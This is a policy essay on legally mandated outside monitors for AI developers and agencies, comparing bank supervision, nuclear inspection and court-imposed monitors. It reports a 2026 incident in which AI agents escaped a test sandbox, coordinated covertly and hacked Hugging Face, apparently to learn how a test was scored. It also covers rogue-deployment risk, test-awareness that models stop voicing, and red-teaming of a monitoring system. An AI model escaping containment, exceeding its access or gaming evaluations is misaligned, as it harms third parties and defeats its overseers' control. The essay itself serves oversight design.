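# Mandatory Access for Outside Monitors of AI in Companies and Government Agencies

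## Outside monitors and what access means

A duty to host an outside monitor legally requires an organisation to give someone it does not control access to its non-public systems, records and staff. Other industries have long had such duties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and an American slaughterhouse may not kill animals for human food unless a federal inspector is present. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites both as precedents for artificial intelligence (AI), where much of the debate still concerns bills, pilot projects and promises by chief executives. Lawmakers disagree about whether a state can lawfully impose the duty on organisations that build or use AI, which of them it should cover, and whether it would work.

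The host is the organisation that must admit an outside monitor. The monitor may be a state inspector, an evaluator, an auditor or a court appointee. Oversight access is the monitor's right to see the host's non-public systems, records and staff.

### Reports, requests and voluntary tests

Most AI laws so far require companies to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach behind it, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies get the power to check. It is unclear how much checking the law allows. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found no independent verification mechanism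 in it. The state receives confidential summaries of risk but not the evaluation data behind them, so officials can see whether a summary is internally consistent but need another source to learn whether it is true.

Better reports would not close that gap. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that companies have good reason to keep many safety details confidential. But they complain that a reader of the public version cannot tell under what conditions a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result.

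A power to request information goes further, but officials have to know what to ask for and whom to ask. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators demand code, data and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). Kwon and Casper point out that a system used only inside a company shows no outward sign that would prompt a demand. They call the problem circular because "oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". A monitor already inside can come across things nobody thought to request.

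Voluntary testing can involve a good deal of access, but developers can refuse it. OpenAI's safety framework provides for outside evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's provides for evaluation by external parties "as appropriate". Brundage and colleagues note that private contracts set the conditions, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what the evaluator publishes. Charnock and colleagues list, among the ways to reassure developers, a clause that would let developers withdraw before the findings come out. A legal duty removes the option of refusing, though it can still leave plenty to negotiate.

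### Levels of access

How much a monitor can find out depends on what it is allowed to access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) supplied much of the vocabulary for types of access: black-box (inputs and outputs only), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (the full system) and "outside-the-box" (contextual information about the system). For a legal duty, it is easier to start with access to documents and work towards access to the system's internals.

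A monitor with access to documents reads what the host has written, such as risk assessments, incident reports, internal policies and perhaps board minutes. In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on risks from automated research. A careful reader can discover from documents that a company tested its safeguards only against weak attacks, but can't discover anything that nobody wrote down.

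A monitor with **black-box access** sends the model questions or tasks through an interface and studies the answers, as METR did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in the summer of 2026. Some developers also show the evaluator the model's written reasoning or switch off its safety filters. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), no sample of questions can efficiently cover everything a user might type, so results depend on the evaluator's technique, and the method has proved unreliable at finding backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). Outside researchers often get only black-box access. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) attributes the growing secrecy to competition between developers.

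**Model internals.** A monitor with white-box access can examine a model's computation, including its activations, which are the intermediate values the model produces while it works on a prompt. Anyone can try this on a model whose developer has published its weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 or the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, by downloading and running it. The developer of a closed model has to grant the monitor access, and takes a greater risk in doing so because anyone who steals the weights has a copy of the product.

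**Staff, logs and live systems.** The monitor interviews engineers, reads records of what AI systems did, and tests the company's safeguards while they are running. In early 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). METR described one fault it found as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Charnock and colleagues call this kind of work an embedded assessment, in which the monitor should have the same access as employees doing similar work. But staff may censor themselves when an outsider is in the room, or take the conversation somewhere else.

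The order runs from shallow to deep, but a monitor may have a deeper kind of access without having every shallower one. Someone with a desk in the developer's office and access to logs may have no permission to run the model. Deep access also does not guarantee a reliable conclusion, so Brundage and colleagues grade whole audits on a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels". In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level and recommended the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They judged the third and fourth levels not yet feasible, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth.

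### Internal AI use

Outside evaluators have mostly worked at the second level, shortly before a model goes on sale. That timing suits products much better than internal AI use, in which a developer uses its own models for research, development and operations, often before release. As early as January 2026, Kwon and Casper cited a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI generated about 90% of the company's code.

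The model used inside a company may differ from the one customers get. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, which developers build to comply with any request, and permissions no customer would receive, such as reading the company's private code or launching the training of another model. An evaluator learns little about a model in that position by testing the public version. Whether an agent can do damage also depends on which systems it can reach, who is watching and how fast anyone responds to an alarm. An evaluator who can only query the model through an interface can't see these, even when testing the right model.

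Timing is also a difficulty. Unlike a product, an internal system has no release date. It changes whenever engineers retrain it or connect it to something new, so a finding can be out of date within weeks. Some warning signs also appear only partway through training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's 2025 model o3, in which the share of cases where the model remarked that it might be under test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. A model can later stop voicing such thoughts, and the finished version then shows no trace of them.

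METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether agents inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged it plausible that agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do so in early 2026. The report drew on tests, public literature and information from the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered METR's questionnaire.

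Testing before release is still useful. Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to begin at once, but they also call testing before release important and say that an interface is usually enough for it. They base their case for embedded assessments on two short engagements, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and on a series of accidents.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

An accident in July 2026 moved the debate. During internal cybersecurity tests, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who spent six days on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, about 700 of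 which joined the attack. The agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that, in OpenAI's words, "was not intended for release". OpenAI dates the break-in to 11–13 July; it noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told the public on 21 July. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had already seen models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run.

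A check tied to release would therefore never have applied to that prototype, and Constantin adds that the European Union's rules may not cover it either. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that the industry would not get out of the trap without rules "enforced uniformly and fairly". The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit outside evaluators. In Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), the lawyer Goli Mahdavi cited the incident as one reason for a growing consensus that the pace of frontier development needs limits.

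The incident only partly supports the case for mandatory access. A monitor with access to live systems could have found the evidence in OpenAI's own logs weeks earlier. But OpenAI's staff did find some of it. In late June, the company's security tools raised an alert, responders traced it to the evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. A monitor who saw the same alert but had no power to act on it might have made no difference.

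### Five questions for every case

Schemes that all go by the name of "independent oversight" can differ in almost everything that matters. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who must host? A law can name a few developers, a whole industry or everyone who uses a technology. The state also has to know who is covered. SB 53 has no register of the developers it binds, according to Kwon and Casper, while New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires them to register.

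2. Who appoints the monitor, and who pays? A host that picks its own auditor can shop for a lenient one. Payment and appointment can come apart: the investigators of the Hugging Face incident took no money from OpenAI, but they were there because OpenAI had agreed to let them in.

3. What may the monitor see, and when? The levels of access answer the first half. For the second, a monitor may be present all the time, come on a schedule, come after an incident or arrive unannounced. If the host chooses the moment, it will tend to choose one when it expects a good result.

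4. Whom does the monitor tell? It might be the host's managers, its board, a regulator or the public, and somebody has to decide what to black out. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, apart from a general account of the terms. The investigators, for their part, attached a statement on whether the redactions mattered to their conclusions.

5. What follows from a bad finding? Charnock and colleagues recommend that the developer publish a plan in response and that serious unresolved concerns go to its board, with government as the later resort. In a voluntary scheme it is hard to ask for much more. A statute can attach fines, or an order to stop.

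### Who the duty falls on

The proposals now before California legislators are narrow. A member of the State Assembly introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) announced the bill, with two advocacy groups as co-sponsors. AB 1 is a targeted mandate aimed at frontier developers. A universal mandate would require every organisation that builds or uses AI to host a monitor, including banks with credit-scoring models, clinics that use AI to transcribe consultations, and two-person firms that draft invoices with a chatbot. Nuclear and meat inspection fall between the two, since each applies to only one industry.

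One practical reason to keep the duty narrow is that few organisations can do this work. Charnock and colleagues expect that even voluntary assessments at the leading companies will pull evaluators away from other tasks. The most capable models and the riskiest internal uses are also concentrated in those companies. But a clinic can harm a patient with a mediocre model, and the set of models that count as "the frontier" keeps changing. Brundage and colleagues include only systems no more than a year behind the best, so a model can drop out of the category without becoming any safer.

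Widening the duty also changes what the monitor sees. A frontier developer's most sensitive material is likely to be its weights, code and training methods, which rivals would like to have, while the clinic's is patients' records. The competition objection is therefore strongest against the targeted mandate and the privacy objection against the universal one, although a developer's logs can also contain personal data.

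Monitoring AI in government agencies raises different problems from monitoring it in companies. A company can resist a state inspector by citing its rights against searches or its trade secrets, while an agency is more likely to cite official secrecy or laws that seal the personal files it keeps. Independence is harder to arrange because the same state may employ both the monitor and the people being monitored, in which case a legislature, a court or a statute needs to protect the monitor. If the agency bought its AI from a contractor, the agency may hold the logs and the decisions while the contractor holds the model, so a monitor with rights over the agency alone can't inspect the model. Fines are also a weak deterrent when they only move public money from one account to another.

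## Bank examiners

The United States has sent examiners into its national banks since the 1860s, and people who want government staff inside AI companies often propose copying them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, models its team of AI examiners on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams for the largest banks. Regulators call this work supervision, to distinguish it from writing the rules. Supervisors can demand non-public information at any time, without suspecting an offence, and they have discretion over how to act on what they learn. Economists have had decades to study whether supervision makes banks safer.

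### Powers and money

The central US statute is section 481 of title 12 of the U.S. Code, reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*. It requires the Comptroller of the Currency to appoint examiners for every national bank. The examiners may look into "all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. If one of the bank's affiliates refuses an examination, the bank faces a fine of up to $5,000 for each day of refusal and can forfeit its rights as a bank. If a bank has not acted on the Comptroller's recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may publish the examination report after giving 90 days' notice.

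Banks must disclose a great deal to a few authorized examiners, but the law keeps other inspectors out. State examiners, for instance, may review a national bank's records only to check compliance with laws on unclaimed property.

Under a separate act of 1956, the Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own the banks, so a group like Citigroup has examiners from both agencies. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks. Its officials may enter any of a bank's business premises, without notice if a warning would spoil the inspection. The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) treats these visits and remote analysis as the two halves of supervision. An earlier ECB draft required a formal supervisory decision before every inspection. The ECB's *Public consultation on a draft guide to on-site inspections*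 describes each inspection as a snapshot, with a fixed period for the work. Mondaq's *Quick Take* (2018) put the number of inspections at about 300 a year for roughly 125 banks.

Banks pay for most of this supervision. The Comptroller sets fees that cover its costs, and can pay examiners outside the civil-service salary scales. Since the fees go to the agency and the agency assigns the staff, a bank can't reward a lenient examiner or hire a different one. But it can sometimes change agencies. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide left the Comptroller for the Office of Thrift Supervision, which was also funded by fees and had a reputation for being gentler. Congress voted to abolish that office in 2010.

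### A year inside a large bank

*Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, 2017) is the best public description of examiners' daily work. Everyone who wrote it worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and they set out to describe its methods, not to judge them.

In 2014 each of the largest firms had its own team of between eight and 21 people, twelve on average. Specialists in particular risks, such as credit or liquidity (whether a bank can pay out cash when customers ask for it), added nine on average. Michael Bennett, who argues in an online essay for supervising AI developers in the same way, puts the staff at 15 to 20 for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A senior officer leads the team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Each of the other members follows a part of the business and meets the executives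 who run it.

At the start of the year, the team plans its work by listing the main risks at the firm and deciding which to study in depth. The bank does not get to see this plan. After that, most of the work is reading. Banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and the team can ask for any other document the firm produces. Supervisors are particularly interested in papers written for the board, because these show what the people making decisions knew. Eisenbach and colleagues acknowledge that the volume makes a full review difficult, so staff mostly look for changes since the last report.

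Examiners also meet with people at the bank, sometimes with an agenda and sometimes without. They ask several people the same question, since inconsistent answers can point to a problem. They also ask executives to explain how they reached a decision, which reveals something about how the firm is run even when the decision was good.

If something looks wrong, the team can open a formal examination. It writes to the bank to announce the subject and request information, and sets out internally what it wants to establish. Examiners test transactions, write up their conclusions, present them at a closing meeting and send a report. Some examinations cover the same subject at several banks at once, which lets supervisors compare practices and spot shared risks. In 2014, formal examinations of single firms took up about an eighth of the staff time the New York Fed devoted to the largest firms, while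 routine monitoring and miscellaneous tasks took up well over half.

Supervisors leave risk management to the bank. They check whether it has a sound process for finding and controlling its risks, and examine the underlying data where they have doubts.

### From a finding to a fix

The mildest formal criticism is a "matter requiring attention", a written notice to the bank's board that describes a weakness and sets a period for fixing it. A more urgent version requires the bank to start fixing the weakness at once. The bank draws up a plan, the examination team reviews it, and someone later checks that the fix works and is likely to last. The next step is a confidential agreement that can restrict what the bank does in the meantime, followed by public orders and fines. Supervisors may skip steps if the problem is serious enough. They also rate the holding company from 1 to 5, and a poor rating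 can stop it from merging or opening branches.

Between January 2011 and November 2014, the largest firms supervised by the New York Fed received about 1,340 ordinary notices and 160 urgent ones, but only about 20 formal public actions. About half of the ordinary notices were still open at the end of the period. The rest had stayed open for an average of 1.4 years before supervisors closed them. A large bank typically has many unresolved findings at any time, and nearly all of them are secret.

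Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority can also require a report by a "skilled person", usually an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The regulator decides what the report must cover. It can appoint the reviewer directly or let the bank nominate one for approval, and the bank pays either way, sometimes millions of pounds. This power might be very useful to a regulator with few AI specialists. But a consulting firm that reviews a bank this year may hope to sell it advice next year, and so be tempted to go easy on it. Direct appointment only partly removes that temptation.

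### Whether examination changes what banks do

The effect of supervision is hard to measure because risky banks get more of it, so a simple comparison would make examiners look like a cause of trouble. Economists have therefore looked for cases in which the amount of supervision changed for reasons unrelated to a bank's risk.

*On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending*, by Diana Bonfim and her co-authors, compares Portuguese banks' lending decisions before and after a series of special inspections of their loan books. A "zombie" firm can't service its debts but survives because its bank keeps lending to it, often to avoid admitting a loss. The paper finds that an inspected bank became about 20% less likely to refinance a zombie firm, and that such firms then defaulted. Portugal's central bank already held detailed data on these loans, so the change after the inspections is fairly direct evidence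 for giving monitors access rather than relying on reports.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, compares similar banks that received different amounts of attention from Federal Reserve supervisors. The largest banks in each of the Fed's twelve districts get extra attention, so a medium-sized bank may rank near the top in one district while a similar bank ranks far down in another. The banks with more attention held safer loans, had steadier results and suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less, which is some evidence against the common complaint that supervision holds back business.

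In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighbouring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of the staff did not move, and examinations became much rarer for a time. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that associations in the district took on more risk than similar ones elsewhere, and that the failures that followed cost more.

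Federal Reserve employees wrote all the American studies, and the Fed has an interest in the answer, although the 1983 move concerned a different agency. A bigger limitation for this report is that all these studies deal with lending. Bad loans eventually show up as losses, so a researcher can tell afterwards whether the examiners made a difference. Nobody has an equally good record of AI risks that never led to harm.

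### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can also find the right problem and fail to get it fixed. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. In a review published the following month, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, blamed the bank's managers first but also criticized the Fed's own supervisors. He found that they had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, and that when they did identify weaknesses, they did not make sure the bank fixed them quickly enough.

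At the time of the collapse the bank had 31 open findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. It failed partly because it had taken a simple risk by buying long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In 2020 and 2021 examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no finding about them until November 2022. They also planned to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed before they had finished.

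Barr described a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking agreement before they acted. The San Francisco Fed supervised this bank, but the New York figures suggest that such slowness was normal. If a fix normally takes more than a year, a monitor with full access and good judgement can still be too late. OpenAI's staff likewise had some of the evidence in June 2026 but let the test continue.

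### Capture

Supervisors may also hesitate because they have come to see things the bank's way. Regulatory capture is the tendency of a monitor to serve the interests of the organisation it monitors. Bennett distinguishes a material form, in which examiners hope for a better-paid job at the bank, from a cultural form, in which they spend so much time with bankers that they pick up the bankers' assumptions. He thinks capture is one of the few regulatory problems that supervision makes worse. Supervisors have wide discretion and do most of their work in secret, so outsiders can't easily tell a sensible compromise from undue leniency.

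In 2009 the New York Fed received an unusually frank account of cultural capture. After the financial crisis its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed staff and described a habit of deferring to the banks, an excessive search for consensus and a fear of speaking up. One employee said capture had set in within three weeks. The report was confidential but later became public.

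One remedy is to rotate examiners. The Federal Reserve limits staff to five years with the same large bank, apart from special cases, and the senior officers overseeing the New York Fed's largest firms had stayed for an average of about 2.3 years. Rotation brings in people who do not share the old team's assumptions, but it also loses knowledge. Because tenures are that short and fixes take 1.4 years, the officer who raises a problem will often have moved on before the bank has solved it.

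Another remedy is a cooling-off period. The Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005) traces the American rule, now in section 1820(k) of title 12, to the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. For one year after leaving the agency, a senior examiner may not take paid work from a bank he or she examined. Penalties go up to $250,000 and a five-year ban from the industry. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), the rule covers only people with continuing, broad and lead responsibility for a bank who held that role for at least two of their last twelve months, which excludes most members of a twenty-person team. The chair of the Federal Reserve can also waive it in individual cases. The rule does little to deter an examiner who can wait a year. Peter Wills, a researcher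 who favours supervision of AI developers, recommends several years instead.

New York Fed supervisory teams used to have offices inside the banks and spent about 90% of their hours there. By 2014 that share had fallen to about 55%, and the Fed was permanently moving the teams to its own building. Remote access to the banks' systems had made on-site offices less necessary, and managers wanted the analysts to be more independent and to talk to each other.

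Nuclear regulators have kept their inspectors on site because pipes and pumps are hard to check from an office. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves a resident inspector to another plant after seven years at most. On-site inspectors still missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that boric acid, which had been leaking for years, had eaten a cavity roughly the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the pressure. Inspectors knew about some of the symptoms, including filters that kept clogging with rust, but neither they nor the operator connected them in time.

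### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

American bank supervision grew after the financial crisis. Lucca and Townsend put the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff at about 4,500 in 2015, about 50% more than before the crisis. Regulators have since moved to scale supervision back. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve told staff it would cut the supervision division at its Washington headquarters by about 30% by the end of 2026. That month the Comptroller and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed to reserve formal criticism mainly for practices likely to do material financial harm.

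Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr as vice chair for supervision, has defended the change as a matter of priorities. In *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, Bowman (2026) says supervisors should concentrate on the things that make banks fail. This argument has some merit, since a bank with dozens of open findings may spend its effort on the easy ones, and Silicon Valley Bank failed despite 31 findings. But poor management usually comes before the financial damage, and an examiner who has to wait for a material risk to the bank's finances may have little time left to act. In Kandrac and Schlusche's case, the harm from lighter examination took years to appear, so calm in the banking system today is weak evidence that the cuts are safe.

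### What examiners see of banks' own AI

Examiners can legally examine a bank's AI because the statute covers all the bank's affairs. Until 2026, they could base their requests on detailed guidance from 2011, known as SR 11-7, which set out how banks should develop, test and independently challenge the mathematical models they use to value assets or approve loans. On 17 April 2026, the banking agencies replaced it with narrower guidance that excludes AI agents and generative AI, which produces text or other content.

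Bowman explained that supervisors had gradually applied the old guidance beyond its purpose. She expects banks to rely on their other risk-management and governance practices for the newer systems, and the agencies are also rewriting their guidance on technology from outside suppliers. American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old guidance suited language models poorly but criticizes the lack of a replacement. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests its AI agents and who is responsible for them. Banks now have a published standard for simple credit-scoring formulas but no comparable one for agents that can move money.

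In *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, Bowman (2026) invited comments in July 2026 on draft international guidance from the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the main economies. The board planned to finish the guidance by the end of the year.

A clearer standard would not solve everything. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, point out that a traditional scorecard was a short list of factors that an examiner could read and question. A bank now often rents its AI from a developer who keeps changing it, and the bank can't fully inspect it. Juneja and Sane want examiners to spend less time on documents about the model and more on how it behaves in use. The bank would record every decision, the version of the system that made it, and any human override, and would keep a tested way to return to the previous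 version.

Juneja and Sane give the example of a bank that uses AI to decide which late borrowers get a phone call from an employee and which get only automated messages. The bank keeps a small share of accounts on the old method. If the new system starts to neglect one group of customers, staff can see it by comparing the two and switch back the same day. An examiner could check all this without looking inside the model. But Juneja and Sane accept that the method works only where people can see the harm and undo it. For catastrophic or irreversible harm, which is what worries people most about frontier developers, they rely on controls in advance.

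### Supervising AI developers like banks

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes barring companies from training models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and attend internal meetings. They would also learn about internal AI use. At first they might do little beyond spreading good safety practices from one developer to another. If serious risks emerged, they could delay a release, demand changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

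Wills's longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, would allow supervision of an industry only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal and where the goal justifies the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He concedes that these officials may act arbitrarily, leave companies unsure how to comply, or become a target for hackers.

Bennett asks why only finance and nuclear power have full-time supervision of individual firms. He answers that companies learn to satisfy a predictable report without reducing the risk behind it, that the firms are too complicated for an occasional visitor to understand, and that things can go wrong between visits. All of that seems true of frontier AI. He adds that full-time supervision is practical only where accidents would be very damaging and there are few firms. He counts 54 nuclear plants and eight top-tier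 bank holding companies in the US, compared with three to six American companies at the AI frontier. He also warns that nuclear and bank supervision may exist partly because of politics, so their existence doesn't prove that they are the right model.

The small number of firms is the strongest part of the comparison, but it holds only for the targeted version of the duty. Americans for Responsible Innovation would cover what it describes as a handful of developers, those that have used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Nobody could find a team of twenty for every clinic with a transcription tool, and the cost would also be a problem for small firms. Bank regulators examine smaller banks annually and keep permanent teams at the giants. A similar tiered system could work for AI, and Bennett suggests one in case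 frontier capabilities become cheap enough for many more companies.

A bank also needs a charter to operate, and it could lose that charter if it refuses an examiner's requests. AI developers have no charter to lose, so Wills's proposal needs its prohibition, and a legislature could not simply assign bank examiners to OpenAI.

The lack of an agreed measure of AI risk is harder to deal with. Bank supervisors argue about judgement calls, but they can start from a bank's capital and cash, and nuclear engineers can estimate how often a reactor core is likely to be damaged. Bennett thinks the lack of such numbers in AI favours supervision, because a legislature can't write good fixed rules for something nobody knows how to measure. This is a convincing argument against rigid rules, but it is less convincing as evidence that supervision would work. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank took years to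 issue a finding on interest-rate risk, even though bankers have measured it for decades. A supervisor who has only a professional hunch will find it harder to overrule a confident company, and an outsider will find it harder to notice that the supervisor has become too lenient.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Frontier Scenario*, a fictional account of how the blueprint would work, offers a partial answer. In it, a developer publishes the level of capability at which it must add safeguards, and government testers later find that its new model has crossed that level in cyberattack tests. The company has seven days to respond and halts internal use of the model in the meantime, as its own published framework requires. With a commitment specific enough to test, and federal minimum standards to stop companies from setting easy ones, the supervisors don't need a universal measure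 of risk. The blueprint still leaves the level of those minimum standards to the regulator's judgement.

Events in the story also move much faster than in banking. A frontier developer can train and replace a model in less time than a bank takes to close an ordinary finding. The blueprint would add an emergency power to halt development or use immediately. A halt would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would give examiners a faster tool than a notice to the board. But it would not remove the reluctance Barr described, and a wrong order could cost a developer a lot of money.

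Where the examiners should work is a smaller question. The story puts ten to twelve of them permanently inside the company and presents this as the Federal Reserve's practice at the largest banks, although the New York Fed had by then been moving its teams out of the banks for about a decade. Bennett expects most AI supervision to be remote too, except for close study of a model's internals, which he would keep at the developer's offices so that no copy of the weights has to leave.

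Recruitment may matter more than either. AI companies can pay qualified people far more than a government usually does. The Comptroller's freedom to set salaries is a useful precedent, and Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* goes further, proposing an industry-funded body that would do the job and could pay market wages. Higher pay would help an agency hire good examiners, but many would still have to supervise companies where they used to work or might want to work next.

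## Monitors imposed after wrongdoing

American companies that break the law, or are accused of it, sometimes have to accept an outside monitor as part of the outcome. This could happen to an AI developer too, even though it has no bank charter. The monitor is usually a lawyer or consultant in private practice, and the company pays. Apple had to accept one under a court judgment, HSBC under a deal with prosecutors, and Facebook under a settlement with a regulator. These differences affected what the monitors could see and who could read their findings.

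### Apple

In 2013 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, found that Apple had helped five of the six largest American publishers conspire to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to adopt antitrust policies and staff training, and to accept a monitor to review them. The Department of Justice explained in a January 2014 brief that Cote had found Apple's executives less than candid at trial and had doubted that the company would learn to respect the law on its own.

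The plaintiffs (the Justice Department, 31 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico) recommended candidates for monitor. Apple could object to them but could propose its own only if the plaintiffs agreed. In October 2013 the judge appointed Michael Bromwich, a lawyer who had been a monitor several times before, always at organizations that had agreed to have one.

Apple and Bromwich fell out almost immediately, as the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Apple Inc.; Texas v. Apple Inc* (2015) recounts. Bromwich's task was to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple assumed he would wait until then. But he had gathered from private conversations with the judge that she wanted a fast start, and within six days he asked to interview members of the board. When Apple's outside lawyers resisted, he wrote to the chief executive, Tim Cook, and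 later to the directors, asking to deal with them without the lawyers in between. He told one director that a monitor has to "crawl into a company".

Bromwich's fees made the dispute worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15% administrative fee, plus $1,025 an hour for a colleague who knew antitrust law, which he did not. He billed $138,432 for the first two weeks. Under the court's order, the plaintiffs who had sued Apple approved the terms on which it would pay him. Apple argued that an hourly rate gave him a reason to start early, ask for more interviews and stay longer. The parties later agreed on $1,000 an hour in mediation.

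Apple asked Judge Cote to remove Bromwich. She refused in January 2014, and Apple appealed. The following month the Second Circuit declined to suspend the monitorship, but only after the plaintiffs accepted a narrow reading of it. Bromwich could assess whether Apple's compliance programme was suitable and how the company explained it to staff, but he could not investigate whether staff were obeying antitrust law. He could demand documents and interviews only for that assessment. An evaluator at an AI company under the same terms could read the safety policy and sit in on the training, but could not check whether engineers followed either.

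In May 2015 the court upheld the refusal to remove Bromwich, but called it "remarkable" that an agent of the court had let one side file his sworn statement with its brief. It also called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances". Any replacement would also have charged Apple, though, so the fee was not a reason to disqualify Bromwich in particular.

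Jesse Furman, one of the three judges, agreed with the result but put much of the blame on Apple. The company had ten days to raise any objection with the plaintiffs and could then ask the trial judge for a quick ruling. Instead, it mostly let its complaints pile up. It waited until the 90 days were nearly over to tell the trial judge that Bromwich had started too early.

The case is a weaker precedent for imposed access than it looks, because the way Apple had framed this appeal left the Second Circuit without jurisdiction to decide whether the original order was lawful. It is still of practical use to anyone drafting an AI law. Most of these fights were about things the order could have settled in advance: when the monitor would start, which subjects the monitor could ask about, whether lawyers could be present, and how much the monitor would be paid.

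### HSBC

In December 2012, after an investigation of more than four years into money laundering and sanctions breaches, HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge but promise to drop it if the company meets certain terms for a set period. One of the terms required HSBC to accept a monitor. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* names him as Michael Cherkasky, chief executive of the consulting firm Exiger.

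Monitors in Justice Department settlements normally see much more than Bromwich could. Gibson Dunn, the law firm that represented Apple in its appeal, sets out the usual terms in its *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), using the mining company Glencore, the defence contractor Raytheon and TD Bank as examples. The monitor gets access to facilities, internal systems, employees and records, and typically runs their own tests. The company must carry out every recommendation unless it persuades the Justice Department otherwise.

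The public usually does not see what monitors find. A member of the public asked to read one of Cherkasky's reports on HSBC, and in January 2016 Judge John Gleeson ruled that it was a judicial document, which the court could release. HSBC and the Justice Department appealed, and in July 2017 the Second Circuit sided with them. According to Justia's summary of the ruling, *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the Constitution leaves law enforcement to the executive, and Gleeson had intruded on that role by overseeing the agreement on his own initiative. *Second Circuit Upholds Prosecutorial Discretion in Deferred Prosecution Agreements* (Junck, Maalouf and Krakaur, 2017) adds that a judge may step in if there is a showing of impropriety. Without one, the judge did not need the report to decide anything, so the public had no presumptive right to read it.

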